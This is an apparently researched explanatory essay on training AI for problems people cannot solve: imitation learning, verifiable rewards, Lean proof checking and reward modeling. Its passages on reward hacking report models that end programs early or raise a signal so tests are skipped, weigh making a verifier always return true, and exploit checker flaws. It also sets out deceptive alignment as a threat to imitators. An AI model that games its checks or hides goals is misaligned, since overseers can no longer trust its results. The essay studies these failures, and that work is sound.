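# Training AI on problems beyond human ability: alternatives to imitating human reasoning

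## Why does copying human reasoning run out on problems people cannot solve?

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program adjusts itself until its results are good, instead of following a method that engineers have written out. This requires a standard for "good" results, which people have mostly supplied by writing the text that language models learn to continue, labelling pictures and rating answers. This works as long as people can do the task, or can at least tell whether the result is right. Many of the tasks people would most like to hand to AI, such as running an economic policy or settling an open question in science, don't meet that condition.

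Researchers have proposed several ways to get past this limit. A program can check results. A model can learn what people want and look for its own way to achieve it, or people can approve its steps one at a time. People can break a hard question into parts that they and the AI can answer, use one AI to help them judge another's work, or have two AIs debate in front of them. They can also train a model on easier problems and hope the training carries over, or look inside the model to see what it has learned. All of these methods aim to replace or extend plain copying, which has an unusually simple safety argument and can do somewhat better than the people it copies.

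### Training signals

A training signal is information about how good a learning system's output was. It can be an example to copy, a label or a reward. A system cannot be trained without one, which is the starting point of *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018).

Imitation learning trains a model on examples of what a demonstrator did. In the usual set-up, as *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes it, each example pairs a situation with the demonstrator's action, with no reward attached. Training raises the probability that the model gives to that action. The result is a policy, a rule that turns a situation into an action or an answer. Roboticists call the most direct version behaviour cloning, and the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) recommends demonstrations where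 showing a robot the task is easier or safer than programming it or letting it experiment. Language models begin the same way, with the text so far as the situation and the next word as the action. Christiano (2016), in *How common is imitation?*, pointed out that much of machine learning is effectively imitation, since object recognition systems copy human labellers and translation systems copy human translators.

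Reinforcement learning trains a policy without examples to copy. The policy tries something and receives a number, the reward, and training shifts it towards whatever received higher rewards. The reward may come from the score in a game, a program that checks the answer, or a judge, which is a person or model that evaluates the answer. Nobody needs to be able to do the task as long as something can score the attempts, so the policy can find solutions that nobody showed it.

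Reinforcement learning can also find solutions nobody wanted. In reward hacking, a model earns high reward by exploiting errors in the reward instead of doing the task. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) gives a toy example. Each prompt contains a rule that replaces each digit with a pair of digits, and six digits to convert, so the correct answer has twelve digits. The checker examines only the last two, so an answer with ten wrong digits and a correct final pair earns the same reward as a fully correct answer.

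The same thing happens in less artificial settings. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compared DeepSeek-V3, a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, with R1-Zero, a related model given further reinforcement learning. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes at a rate of 0.6%, compared with 13.9% for R1-Zero, but warns against generalizing from one model family tested under one protocol.

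### Four kinds of hard problem

Different kinds of problems beyond human ability need quite different training signals. The forum post *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* compares sorting tasks into easy and hard to verify to sorting birds into ravens and non-ravens. Four kinds are worth distinguishing when choosing a training signal.

A machine can check some answers. The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives the example of finding the smallest hexagon that will hold eleven unit hexagons. Finding a good packing is hard, but a short program can confirm that a proposed packing fits and measure the outer hexagon.

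Other answers people can recognise without being able to produce them. Wei's example is a website like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to write and which any layperson can quickly try out. (The layperson would miss a security hole, so part of even that job is harder to judge than it looks.)

People can judge some answers only with help. Wei notes that checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it. This problem grows with the size of the work. Christiano and colleagues mention managing the security of a large computer network, where no single person can take in enough of the data to judge whether an AI is doing it well.

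In the last kind of problem, answers can be checked only after years, or never. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a second, but it would take years to find out whether it does people any good. Economic policy is even harder to check, because a government can watch growth for several years after adopting a policy but can never see what the rejected policy would have done.

The 2018 paper sorts training signals into three classes, and the four kinds of problem fit into them fairly well. An "algorithmic" signal can be computed by a program, as in playing a board game, and machine-checkable problems have this kind of signal. A "human" signal comes from people who demonstrate or judge, as in classifying images or driving "well". Problems whose answers people can only recognise have a human signal, but only as a verdict, which is enough for reinforcement learning and useless for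 imitation. The third class, "beyond human", includes long-term prediction and the design of a transit system. Problems that people cannot judge unaided, or cannot judge in time, belong to this class, for which the authors saw no general method in 2018.

In practice, developers facing such a problem use a proxy, a quick measurement that correlates with what they want. Christiano and colleagues give the example of measuring users' reported satisfaction as a proxy for long-term benefit to society. A system that maximises this proxy hard enough may reward hack by keeping up false appearances or manipulating users into giving high ratings.

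Imitation stops working before human judgement does. If nobody can solve a problem, there is no human solution to copy, whether or not people could check one.

### The case for copying people

The argument for accepting this limit is about safety. In *Against mimicry*, an essay on Arbital, Paul Christiano, the first author of the 2018 paper, considers a "copycat", an AI that predicts what its user would do in its situation and does that. Such an AI "never does anything you wouldn't do", so it will not carry out an elaborate plan to take over the world unless its user would. Christiano thought this protection was exceptionally simple and easy to understand, and he took the idea more seriously than its reputation suggested, although he rejects it at the end of the essay.

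Michael Cohen of the University of California, Berkeley, and Marcus Hutter of Google DeepMind take this point much further in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. They argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few who did would then accept human extinction. An imitator that seized control and let humanity die out would therefore be a terrible imitation of a person on both counts, and anybody could tell the difference. Because training pushes the imitator towards being indistinguishable from people, they think anyone who expects a lethal result needs to explain carefully how the training would go wrong.

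They examine six such stories, and in most of them some part inside the imitator takes over its behaviour. Perhaps the most serious is deceptive alignment, in which training produces an inner part that has its own goals and works out that it is in training. It imitates people well so that training will not change it, then pursues its own goals once people use the system.

Cohen and Hutter have two replies. First, a scheming component would exist only because it improves the next prediction, so nothing in its experience gives it reason to model a world that continues after that prediction. Second, its only useful job during training is to pass along the output of the component that does the imitating. They argue that something much simpler could do this job, so training should replace the schemer. They admit that the second reply is not conclusive, because it depends on how the network is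 built.

David Krueger raises a different objection. "Achieve this goal optimally" is often a simpler idea than "achieve it as a human would", so a learner that favours simpler explanations might settle on the optimal version. Cohen and Hutter answer that a model clever enough to take over the world could also tell a human plan from an optimal one, and that its data are full of people who are plainly not optimising.

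The argument depends on the imitation being good where it matters, including in situations the demonstrator never met. An earlier paper, *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021), addresses this formally. It describes an imitator that deliberately underestimates the probability of each action and uses the leftover probability to ask the demonstrator what to do. The requests soon become rare, and events unfold much as they would have with the demonstrator in charge. Running the design exactly would take far too much computation, so for now it is an ideal to approximate.

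### How imitators outdo the people they copy

An AI that imitated people perfectly would perform exactly as well as they do. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) makes this point and says the usual ways for an imitator to do better are to do the same things faster and to do them more reliably, by smoothing out the inconsistencies in what people do.

Chess experiments have measured this smoothing cleanly. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on records of human games from the website Lichess. The training data contained only moves and results, and each model's data excluded players above a chosen rating. The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500.

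Models outplayed the players they learned from only at low temperature. Temperature controls how strongly a model favours its most probable output, and near zero the model nearly always plays its top move. The researchers proved that, under their assumptions, low temperature is necessary. A model that samples moves in the same proportions as its data performs like an average of the players, so it cannot beat the best of them. Taking the top move instead amounts to a majority vote. Weak players blunder in different ways, so in many positions the sound move gets more votes than any single blunder. Lowering the temperature raised the chance of winning, as estimated by the chess engine Stockfish, by about two percentage points on average and by more than five in some positions.

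The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its data were less varied. In their view, a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500 player with random errors added, but the same is not true of a 1500 player compared with a 2000 player. They also state that their results offer no evidence of a model finding solutions that a human expert could not.

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, found the same effect with invented facts. They simulated 100 experts who were each right about only 20% of the facts and made different mistakes. A model trained on their writing answered over 80% of questions correctly. The paper also describes two other ways a model can outperform the experts it learns from. It can learn from each expert mainly on that expert's own subject, if experts write mostly about what they know. It can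 also combine facts known to two different experts to answer a question that neither could.

Combining facts might solve an unsolved problem if the necessary facts are already known and nobody has put them together. Voting won't, because it finds the right answer only when that answer is already the most common one, which it isn't when nobody can solve the problem.

A bolder claim is that imitation has no ceiling in principle. *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book on AI risk, gives the example of a model trained on texts up to 1601 that has to predict each entry in the astronomer Tycho Brahe's journal. Brahe recorded Mars's position in the sky without knowing the laws that governed its motion. To predict the entries really well, the model would have to work out something about planetary motion that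 Brahe never did.

That seems right, but the example works because Brahe's journal recorded measurements of Mars. Human writing contains no comparable record for a theorem nobody has proved or a policy nobody has tried. The page leaves open whether present methods and data are enough, and mentions that language models trained on orbital paths failed to apply Newton's mechanics. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) is more pessimistic, and sees no reason to expect pure imitation to generalise beyond the people it imitates.

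Copying human reasoning may also leave out the learning that happens while someone solves a new problem. That learning usually takes weeks or months, and the written result shows little of it. The discussion under the forum post *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* includes a thought experiment in which a language model is trained on text with every trace of linear algebra removed, then given linear algebra textbooks in its prompt. The post's author predicts that the model could not build on the textbooks, because its weights stay fixed and it reads each sentence with no more background than it had for the one before. Another participant replied that the model can write explanations for its own later use, and that reinforcement learning could teach it to write good ones. The author says nobody has run the experiment.

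Crouse (2025), in *Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us?*, reports that David Silver and Richard Sutton, both known for their work on reinforcement learning, think AI will soon have learned about as much as human data can teach it in fields such as coding and mathematics.

### When the copy cannot match the original

Christiano's own objection to the copycat is less obvious than a limit on skill, and it applies even to easy tasks. Suppose a person is teaching a robot to stack blocks. In 95% of trials the person stacks them in about 3 seconds, and in the other 5% the person knocks them over. The robot cannot move that fast. It can either stack the blocks in 10 seconds or knock them over just as the person does. Which should it do to imitate the person as closely as possible?

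A standard measure of the gap between two patterns of behaviour is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. Write $r(x)$ for the probability that the robot produces outcome $x$ and $h(x)$ for the probability that the human does. Then

$$D(r\,\|\,h)=\sum_x r(x)\,\ln\frac{r(x)}{h(x)}$$

where outcomes with $r(x)=0$ add nothing. If the robot always fails, the sum has a single term, $1\times\ln(1/0.05)=\ln 20$, or about 3.0 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms). Now let the robot stack slowly with some probability $q$, however small. The human never stacks slowly, so $h(\text{slow})=0$, the new term is $q\ln(q/0)$, and the divergence is infinite. By this measure the best imitation is a robot that knocks the blocks over every time.

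Reversing the formula does not help. Ordinary imitation training in effect minimises $D(h\,\|\,r)$, which penalises the robot for giving no probability to things the human does. The human stacks quickly 95% of the time and the robot never can, so the divergence is infinite whatever the robot does and cannot guide its training.

*Against mimicry* argues that two other measures favour constant failure. The first is the chance that robot and human do the same thing, which is 5% if the robot always fails and shrinks as it stacks more often. The second is how hard the two are to tell apart, where the case is a little weaker than Christiano makes it. An observer who sees one trial and makes the best possible guess is right 97.5% of the time, whether the robot always fails or stacks slowly in 95% of trials. The two robots tie on this measure, so it still gives training no reason to prefer the useful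 one.

The user wants the robot to stack the blocks slowly, but the human never does that, so the guarantee that made the copycat attractive would rule it out. Christiano expects this problem wherever machines are better than people at some things and worse at others, which covers most realistic systems.

In Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, Christiano proposes fixing this by having the person do the task in a way the machine can copy. A second AI tries to tell the two apart, which shows the person how the machine's behavior still differs from theirs. If the person starts stacking slowly, the infinite term disappears. But this method can only teach tasks that both the person and the machine can do, so unless the person gets help, it excludes the problems that nobody can solve.

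The other solution is to reintroduce maximisation, for instance by inferring a goal from the person's behaviour and letting the machine pursue it in its own way. Current language models already combine imitation with maximisation. Their developers first train an imitator, then apply reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting too far from it. The usual penalty is the divergence $D$, with the imitator in place of the human.

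Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, showed why keeping a policy close to an imitator of humans protects less than it appears to. Suppose a person would never take some action, but a careful imitator can't rule it out and gives it a probability of one in a thousand. A policy that matches the imitator, including on this action, has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the person. The more novel the situation, the more actions of this kind a sensible imitator has to allow for, and reinforcement learning can exploit them. They proved that after a simple event that has never happened before, some policy earns nearly the maximum reward while staying close to the imitator, however safe the original person was. More training data reduces the problem extremely slowly. When they tried a version of this on Mixtral, an open language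 model, they judged the result bad though not catastrophic.

Cohen's argument that pure imitators are safe does not automatically extend to systems that use an imitator as an anchor for something else.

### Copying a person who has help

The ceiling and the block problem don't rule out copying altogether, because the person giving the demonstration can work with AI. In Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, Christiano grants that an imitator never does better than its expert, but says an expert who uses AI can produce results that "radically exceed human capabilities." He called it a big open question how far this can go.

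Song, Mittal and Jain (2026), in *Learning Beyond What Humans Can Demonstrate*, chose three tasks that operators steering a robot through a virtual-reality headset completed in at most one attempt out of ten: moving a plate of eight loose tomatoes, passing a marker from one gripper to the other and standing it on end, and pouring wine into a glass held by a robotic hand. An AI coding agent then wrote short programs that blocked or softened the commands most likely to cause a failure, and revised them after reviewing recordings of the attempts. With these guardrails, the operators succeeded in 70–90% of attempts. The researchers trained a policy to copy the recordings, including the failed attempts. It succeeded 60–70% of the time with the guardrails still filtering its commands.

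Amplification applies the same idea to reasoning. A person answers a hard question with the help of several copies of the current model, and the next model learns to predict the answers. Both methods train by ordinary imitation, but they still count as alternatives because they don't copy what people work out unaided. For example, no unaided person could have reliably produced the demonstrations that Song's robots learned from.

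## What can an AI learn when an automatic check tells it whether it succeeded?

A system that gets a reliable score for every attempt can learn without demonstrations. This approach first took a program well past human ability in board games, where the rules determine who has won and a computer can play millions of games against itself.

### Learning from wins and losses

*A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go through self-play* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) describes AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that started with the rules of the three games and no human games. Given a position, its neural network assigns a probability to each move and predicts the result. Before each move in training, a search uses the network to explore 800 continuations, with more of them spent on moves that look promising. Because the search looks ahead,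 its choice is usually better than the network's first guess.

Training then pulls the network towards the search. Write $p_a$ for the probability that the network gives to move $a$, $\pi_a$ for the share of the search that went to that move, $v$ for the forecast and $z$ for the actual result (1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss). Apart from a term that keeps the network's weights small, training minimises

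$$(z-v)^2-\sum_a \pi_a\ln p_a$$

The first part shrinks as the forecasts get closer to the real results, and the second shrinks as the network's moves get closer to the search's. A better network gives the next search better starting guesses, which improves the next round of targets. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) independently found the same loop while working on the game of Hex, and called it expert iteration in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*.

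The second part of the formula is ordinary imitation learning. What differs is the demonstrator, which is the system's own search and gets stronger as the policy does. (Training one model to give directly the answers that a slower system produces is called distillation. Amplification has the same shape, with a helped person in place of the search.)

In a match of 1,000 chess games against Stockfish, AlphaZero won 155 and lost 6. An earlier DeepMind experiment, reported in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017), is more informative about imitation. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained one network on expert human games and another by self-play. The network trained on human games was better at predicting human experts' moves, but the self-play network was beating it within 24 hours of training.

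Self-play also gives every stage of training successes and failures to compare, because a player facing a copy of itself wins about half the time, however bad it is. A language model trying to prove a hard theorem may fail at every attempt, leaving no successes to compare.

### Rewarding a language model for right answers

A verifiable reward comes from an automatic check, such as a proof checker, a suite of software tests or a comparison with a reference answer. The best-documented case of training on such rewards is *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek's researchers started with a base model, which had only learned to continue text, and gave it math and coding problems without worked solutions. The model wrote out some reasoning and then an answer. A program either compared the answer with the ground truth, the correct answer known independently of any judge's opinion, or ran the code against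 tests. The model also earned a reward for following the required format.

The resulting model, R1-Zero, improved during training from solving 15.6% of problems in one attempt to 71.0% on the 2024 papers of AIME, an American mathematics competition. Its reasoning became longer, and it went back over its own steps more often, though no one had rewarded it for doing so. The reasoning also mixed languages and was hard to read, which is unsurprising because the reward depended on the answer. DeepSeek began training the released model, R1, on a few thousand readable examples. The company did not use a trained model to score the reasoning because it expected reward hacking at that scale.

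DeepSeek's update rule compares attempts at the same problem with one another. If attempt $i$ earns reward $r_i$, and the group's rewards have mean $\bar r$ and standard deviation $s$, the attempt's advantage is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s}$$

Suppose the model tries a problem eight times and gets it right twice, earning 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25, and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{(2\times0.75^2+6\times0.25^2)/8}=0.433$. Each right attempt has an advantage of $0.75/0.433=+1.73$, and each wrong one has $-0.25/0.433=-0.58$. Training makes every word of the two right attempts more probable, with weight 1.73, and every word of the six wrong ones less probable, with weight 0.58. The changes stay small because training limits how far the policy can move in one update and penalizes it for drifting from a reference model.

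On a harder problem, where only one attempt in eight succeeds, the success gets an advantage of +2.65 and each failure gets −0.38, so rare successes are reinforced more strongly. If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, so all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. This kind of training can therefore make an unlikely solution likely only after the model has produced it. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts will have a success in fewer than 1% of its groups of eight.

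The rule also gives every word of an attempt the same credit, so a false step in an attempt that happened to reach the right answer gets the full +1.73.

### Finding problems of the right difficulty

If a model learns nothing from problems that are too hard or too easy, its developer needs a steady supply of problems in between, and they must get harder as the model improves. One way to get them is to have the model write its own.

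*Absolute Zero* (Zhao et al., 2025) does this with one language model that both proposes small programming puzzles and solves them. The solver has to predict a program's output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits a set of examples. A Python interpreter runs the code to confirm that the puzzle is valid and to check the answer. The proposer's reward is one minus the solver's average success rate, except that puzzles the solver always or never solves earn nothing. A puzzle solved once in eight attempts therefore earns 0.875. This rule favors puzzles that the solver can solve but rarely does, and the update described above reinforces a success most strongly on such puzzles.

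Training used no human-written problems, yet it raised the average mathematics scores of two 7-billion-parameter models by 10.9 and 15.2 percentage points. Both models had already learned from a great deal of human text, so "zero" refers only to the number of human-written problems. The method is also limited to puzzles whose answers the interpreter can check by running code.

DeepMind's AlphaProof applied a similar approach to real mathematics. It works in Lean, a programming language for writing theorems and proofs that a computer can check step by step. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert et al., 2025) describes how a language model translated about a million problems from ordinary language into some 80 million formal statements. AlphaProof then tried to prove or disprove each one, using a search modelled on AlphaZero's, and learned from the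 attempts that Lean accepted. Many translations were wrong, but AlphaProof could still practise on a mistranslated theorem by disproving it.

For the hardest problems, AlphaProof generated many variants of the target, such as simpler cases and generalisations, and trained on those before returning to the original. This partly addresses the all-failures problem, because success on an easier variant provides a training signal. AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, including one that only five contestants solved. A second system solved a geometry problem, and together they earned a silver-medal score. People had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and the solutions took up to three days, far longer than contestants get.

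### What a Lean check guarantees

Lean can verify that a proof proves the statement in the file, but not that the statement is the one people care about. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematicians learning Lean, illustrates this with a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false: $a^n+b^n\neq c^n$ for all natural numbers $a,b,c$ and all $n\geq3$. It fails because Lean counts zero as a natural number, and $0^3+0^3=0^3$. Lean still compiles the statement because it is well-formed.

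Nobody could prove that version, so the mistake would come to light. A misstatement that happens to be true and easy to prove is more dangerous, and it may be hard to spot. For example, one formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relies on over 10,000 lines of definitions beyond those in Mathlib, Lean's expert-checked library of mathematics.

OpenAI's October 2026 release of 722 AI-written mathematics papers shows that a paper's Lean code can be only loosely connected to its main result. Xena counts 290 theorems that came with Lean code. For about 38 of them, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never said it did. One paper proves Lech's conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is a corollary from the same paper.

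Lean checks every proof with a small program, the kernel, and a flaw in it could let a false proof through. De Moura, who created Lean, writes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) that AI agents are very good at finding these flaws. De Moura published two reports on such flaws in August 2026 alone. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, describes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) the worry that an agent told to prove something difficult might find it easier to exploit a kernel bug. Breitner had not seen an agent try this unless it was asked to.

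The Lean developers responded with a checker, con-leche, that comes with a proof that anything it accepts holds in standard set theory. Anthropic's AI model Claude wrote both the checker and the proof under Breitner's supervision. The guarantee assumes that set theory is consistent, and a bug in the compiler that turns con-leche into a running program could still make the result wrong. To guard against such a bug, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into another programming language, Rust, and then to prove that the translation follows the same algorithm, so a false proof would now have to get past both versions.

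### The proofs of late 2026

These precautions soon mattered. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns where the zeta function equals zero. The locations of these zeros govern how regularly the prime numbers are spread out. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) recalls that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated about an AI-assisted proof in 2050.

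Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis as 17 million lines of Lean, without an ordinary paper. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, describes how other people checked it within a day. Mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. Dozens of people compiled the code. Several checkers, including con-leche, then accepted an exported copy of the proof. The copy contained only data, so nothing malicious in the original code could interfere with the checkers. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) found that all 175,187 modules compiled and that the main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms.

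Almost nobody can yet explain why the hypothesis is true. Alpöge's attempt at a readable version of the proof passed 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (quoted in Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*). Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo, who repeated the Lean checks, has drafted a 265-page guide, which he links from *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). It reduces the hypothesis to thirteen statements and relies on the Lean code to prove them. R1-Zero's unreadable reasoning showed the same problem on a smaller scale, because a check on correctness does not push a system to make its work understandable.

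Four days later OpenAI settled how fast computers can multiply large matrices (square tables of numbers). The schoolbook method for two $n\times n$ matrices takes about $n^3$ operations, and better methods had lowered the exponent to about 2.371 by 2024. Many researchers expected the true limit to be 2, but OpenAI showed that it is 9/4.

Maier (2026) explains the two parts of the result in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. In October, OpenAI published a method that multiplies matrices with an exponent of 9/4. Several mathematicians proved this again in other ways, and Shpilka (2026) wrote out an algorithm in *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. The November paper shows that no method can achieve a lower exponent. If one could, we could keep compressing a certain kind of network, which tests whether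 all the words in a list are different, until it was smaller than a separate theorem allows.

OpenAI formalised the exponent in Lean. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) reports that two checkers accepted the proof after an independent rebuild. Here too the formal statement differs slightly from the paper's. The Lean version allows addition, subtraction and multiplication, while the paper also allows division. Maier considers the difference small for the exponent, because Volker Strassen showed in 1973 that removing division leaves the exponent unchanged over infinite number systems. The Lean proof doesn't cover the paper's more precise bound for matrices of a given size.

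### What is public about the training

DeepSeek published its training method for R1, but the records for the 2026 systems mostly describe how people used them. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes the October results to an internal model but does not explain how the company trained it. OpenAI says it is disclosing ten summaries of the model's reasoning, estimates of the computing power used, and figures on the number of problems attempted. An average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's paid service.

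In September, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that an internal system had solved a famous problem about the equations of fluid motion, after its agents had worked for about 88 hours. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician who had spent almost a year on related problems with Alpöge, had been putting unpublished drafts into OpenAI's coding tool. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes Buckmaster's account of asking whether OpenAI had trained the model on those sessions. OpenAI replied that the model had not looked up user data, and did not answer when he asked again about training. Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem*, reports that OpenAI could not rule out that anonymised usage data had helped improve its models, but that no evidence proves the drafts were used. If they were, the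 proof would have come partly from imitating human work as well as from search.

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces passages from Alpöge's account of the collaboration. Alpöge says he guided the work to the right setting by analogy with a simpler case, after which Claude "far outpaced" him.

Verifiable rewards have probably played a large part in recent AI progress. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) calls the ability to design training environments with such rewards one of the core drivers of that progress, including in mathematical research. But outsiders cannot tell how much of the progress came from these rewards and how much came from larger base models, human data or longer searches.

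### New ability or better aim?

Reinforcement learning clearly makes a language model more likely to give right answers, but since 2025 researchers have disputed whether it also lets the model solve problems that the base model could not.

Researchers test this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is right. Suppose a base model solves one problem 50% of the time and another 2% of the time, and training raises the first figure to 95% but lowers the second to zero. With one attempt at each problem, the average score rises from 26% to 47.5%. With 256 attempts at each, the base model almost always solves both, while the trained model solves only the first, so training has raised the single-attempt score but reduced the number of problems the model can solve.

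Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models trained with reinforcement learning to their base models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* Across mathematics, coding and visual reasoning, the trained models solved more problems when allowed only a few attempts at each, but the base models caught up and passed them as the number of attempts reached the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters led by about nine points at 128 attempts per problem. Most of the trained models' solutions were ones the base models were already fairly likely to produce. Distillation from a stronger model widened the range of problems a model could solve, which suggests that the limit came from reinforcement learning and not from the size of the models.

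One reply is that a base model given hundreds of tries at a problem whose answer is a whole number may reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen and colleagues (2025) counted an attempt as a success only if its answer was right and another model judged its reasoning correct. By this measure, the trained model stayed ahead of the base model on AIME problems at every number of attempts $k$ they tried. But Yue and colleagues had read some of the base models' solutions to the hardest problems and found valid reasoning, so lucky guesses can't explain all of the base models' successes.

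Others thought the training had been too short. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *ProRL*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems that included logic puzzles as well as mathematics and code. On some puzzles the starting model failed however many attempts they gave it, and the trained model almost always succeeded. The gains were largest where the starting model was weakest. On some mathematics tests, where it was already good, they saw the same narrowing as Yue and colleagues. (Their starting model was itself a distilled one, so this is not a clean comparison with a base model.)

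A more controlled experiment suggests that the new ability might be combining skills the model already has. Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, taught a model a set of invented operations on strings of letters, then used reinforcement learning on problems that chained two of them. The model got better at longer chains that it had never practised. Reinforcement learning on single operations didn't have this effect, and neither did imitating worked solutions to the two-step problems.

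When a problem takes many steps, it is hard to distinguish making a model more reliable from giving it a new ability. Suppose a proof needs ten steps, and the base model finds each one with probability 0.1. It finds the whole proof once in ten billion attempts on average. If training raises each probability to 0.9, the model succeeds about a third of the time. The base model could already find each step, so in a sense training only made it more reliable, but for any practical purpose the ability to prove the theorem is new. With unlimited attempts, any model that gives every word some probability would eventually write out every proof, so pass@k is informative only for values of $k$ that are practical to run.

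The 2026 results are strong evidence against treating the 2025 finding as a ceiling. Nobody had a proof of the Riemann hypothesis to copy, and it seems implausible that a base model could already produce 17 million lines of checked argument. The results don't show that reinforcement learning alone was responsible, however. *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (Marcus, 2026) argues that AI could not have found the proof without months of guidance from an exceptional mathematician. That objection is much weaker for OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026). Yue and colleagues were probably right about short training runs on small models. Measuring what training contributed in 2026 would require giving the base model the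 same problems, tools and computing budget, and OpenAI's list of disclosures includes no such comparison.

### Where automatic checks run out

Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test". Yudkowsky finds it worrying that this includes making better AI. Williams raises the possibility that the ability does not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding, and that a model able to prove great theorems might still struggle to plan a wedding.

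Most valuable work is hard to check automatically. Li and colleagues give the example of an AI agent carrying out a study in the social sciences. A program can confirm that the agent's code runs, but it can't easily confirm that each choice of method was sensible, or that the agent didn't compute hundreds of statistics on different subgroups and report the most surprising one. Even in mathematics, most proofs are written in ordinary language, and developers who want to reward those have to use another model as a grader, which brings back the problem of whether to trust the grader.

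A partial check is attractive because it takes fewer resources, but models learn to exploit what it misses. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) describes a case from OpenAI's own training of a reasoning model on coding tasks, with a reward for passing all the tests. The model learned to end the program before all the tests had run, and to raise a signal that made the testing software skip them. Both tricks worked across many tasks and spread through the training run. In another task, the model considered in its written reasoning making the function that verified its work always return "true". Li and colleagues mention models that edit the tests themselves, and note that in some cases such cheating has spread to dishonest behaviour unrelated to coding.

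The update rule explains why cheating gets worse on harder problems. If a model makes eight attempts at a task it cannot do, and only the one that skips the tests passes, that attempt gets an advantage of +2.65 and the seven honest attempts get −0.38 each. On an easy task, the honest attempts would pass too, so the update would not reinforce any of the eight. Lean's developers can respond to a flaw by adding independent checkers, because they know exactly what a valid proof is. Passing a test suite, however, is only evidence that a program works, because the suite tries a limited number of inputs.

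## Can an AI learn what people want and find its own way to it?

Nobody can write a program that checks whether a city plan is good, but people have some idea of what they want from one. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* proposes learning a reward from people (the "What?") and using reinforcement learning to find a policy that achieves it (the "How?"). A system that imitates a person has to learn both from that person, including their mistakes. The paper's example of success is a move by AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program, that no human would have recommended and that turned a game of Go in its favour.

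People can show what they want by acting or by judging what somebody else has done. Researchers have tried to learn from both.

### Inferring goals from behaviour

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an AI is given a reward and learns behaviour that earns it. Inverse reinforcement learning reverses this by inferring a reward that would explain someone's behaviour. A robot that sees a person walk around a flower bed every day can infer that trampling the flowers is bad, and then plan a shorter route around the bed that the person never took.

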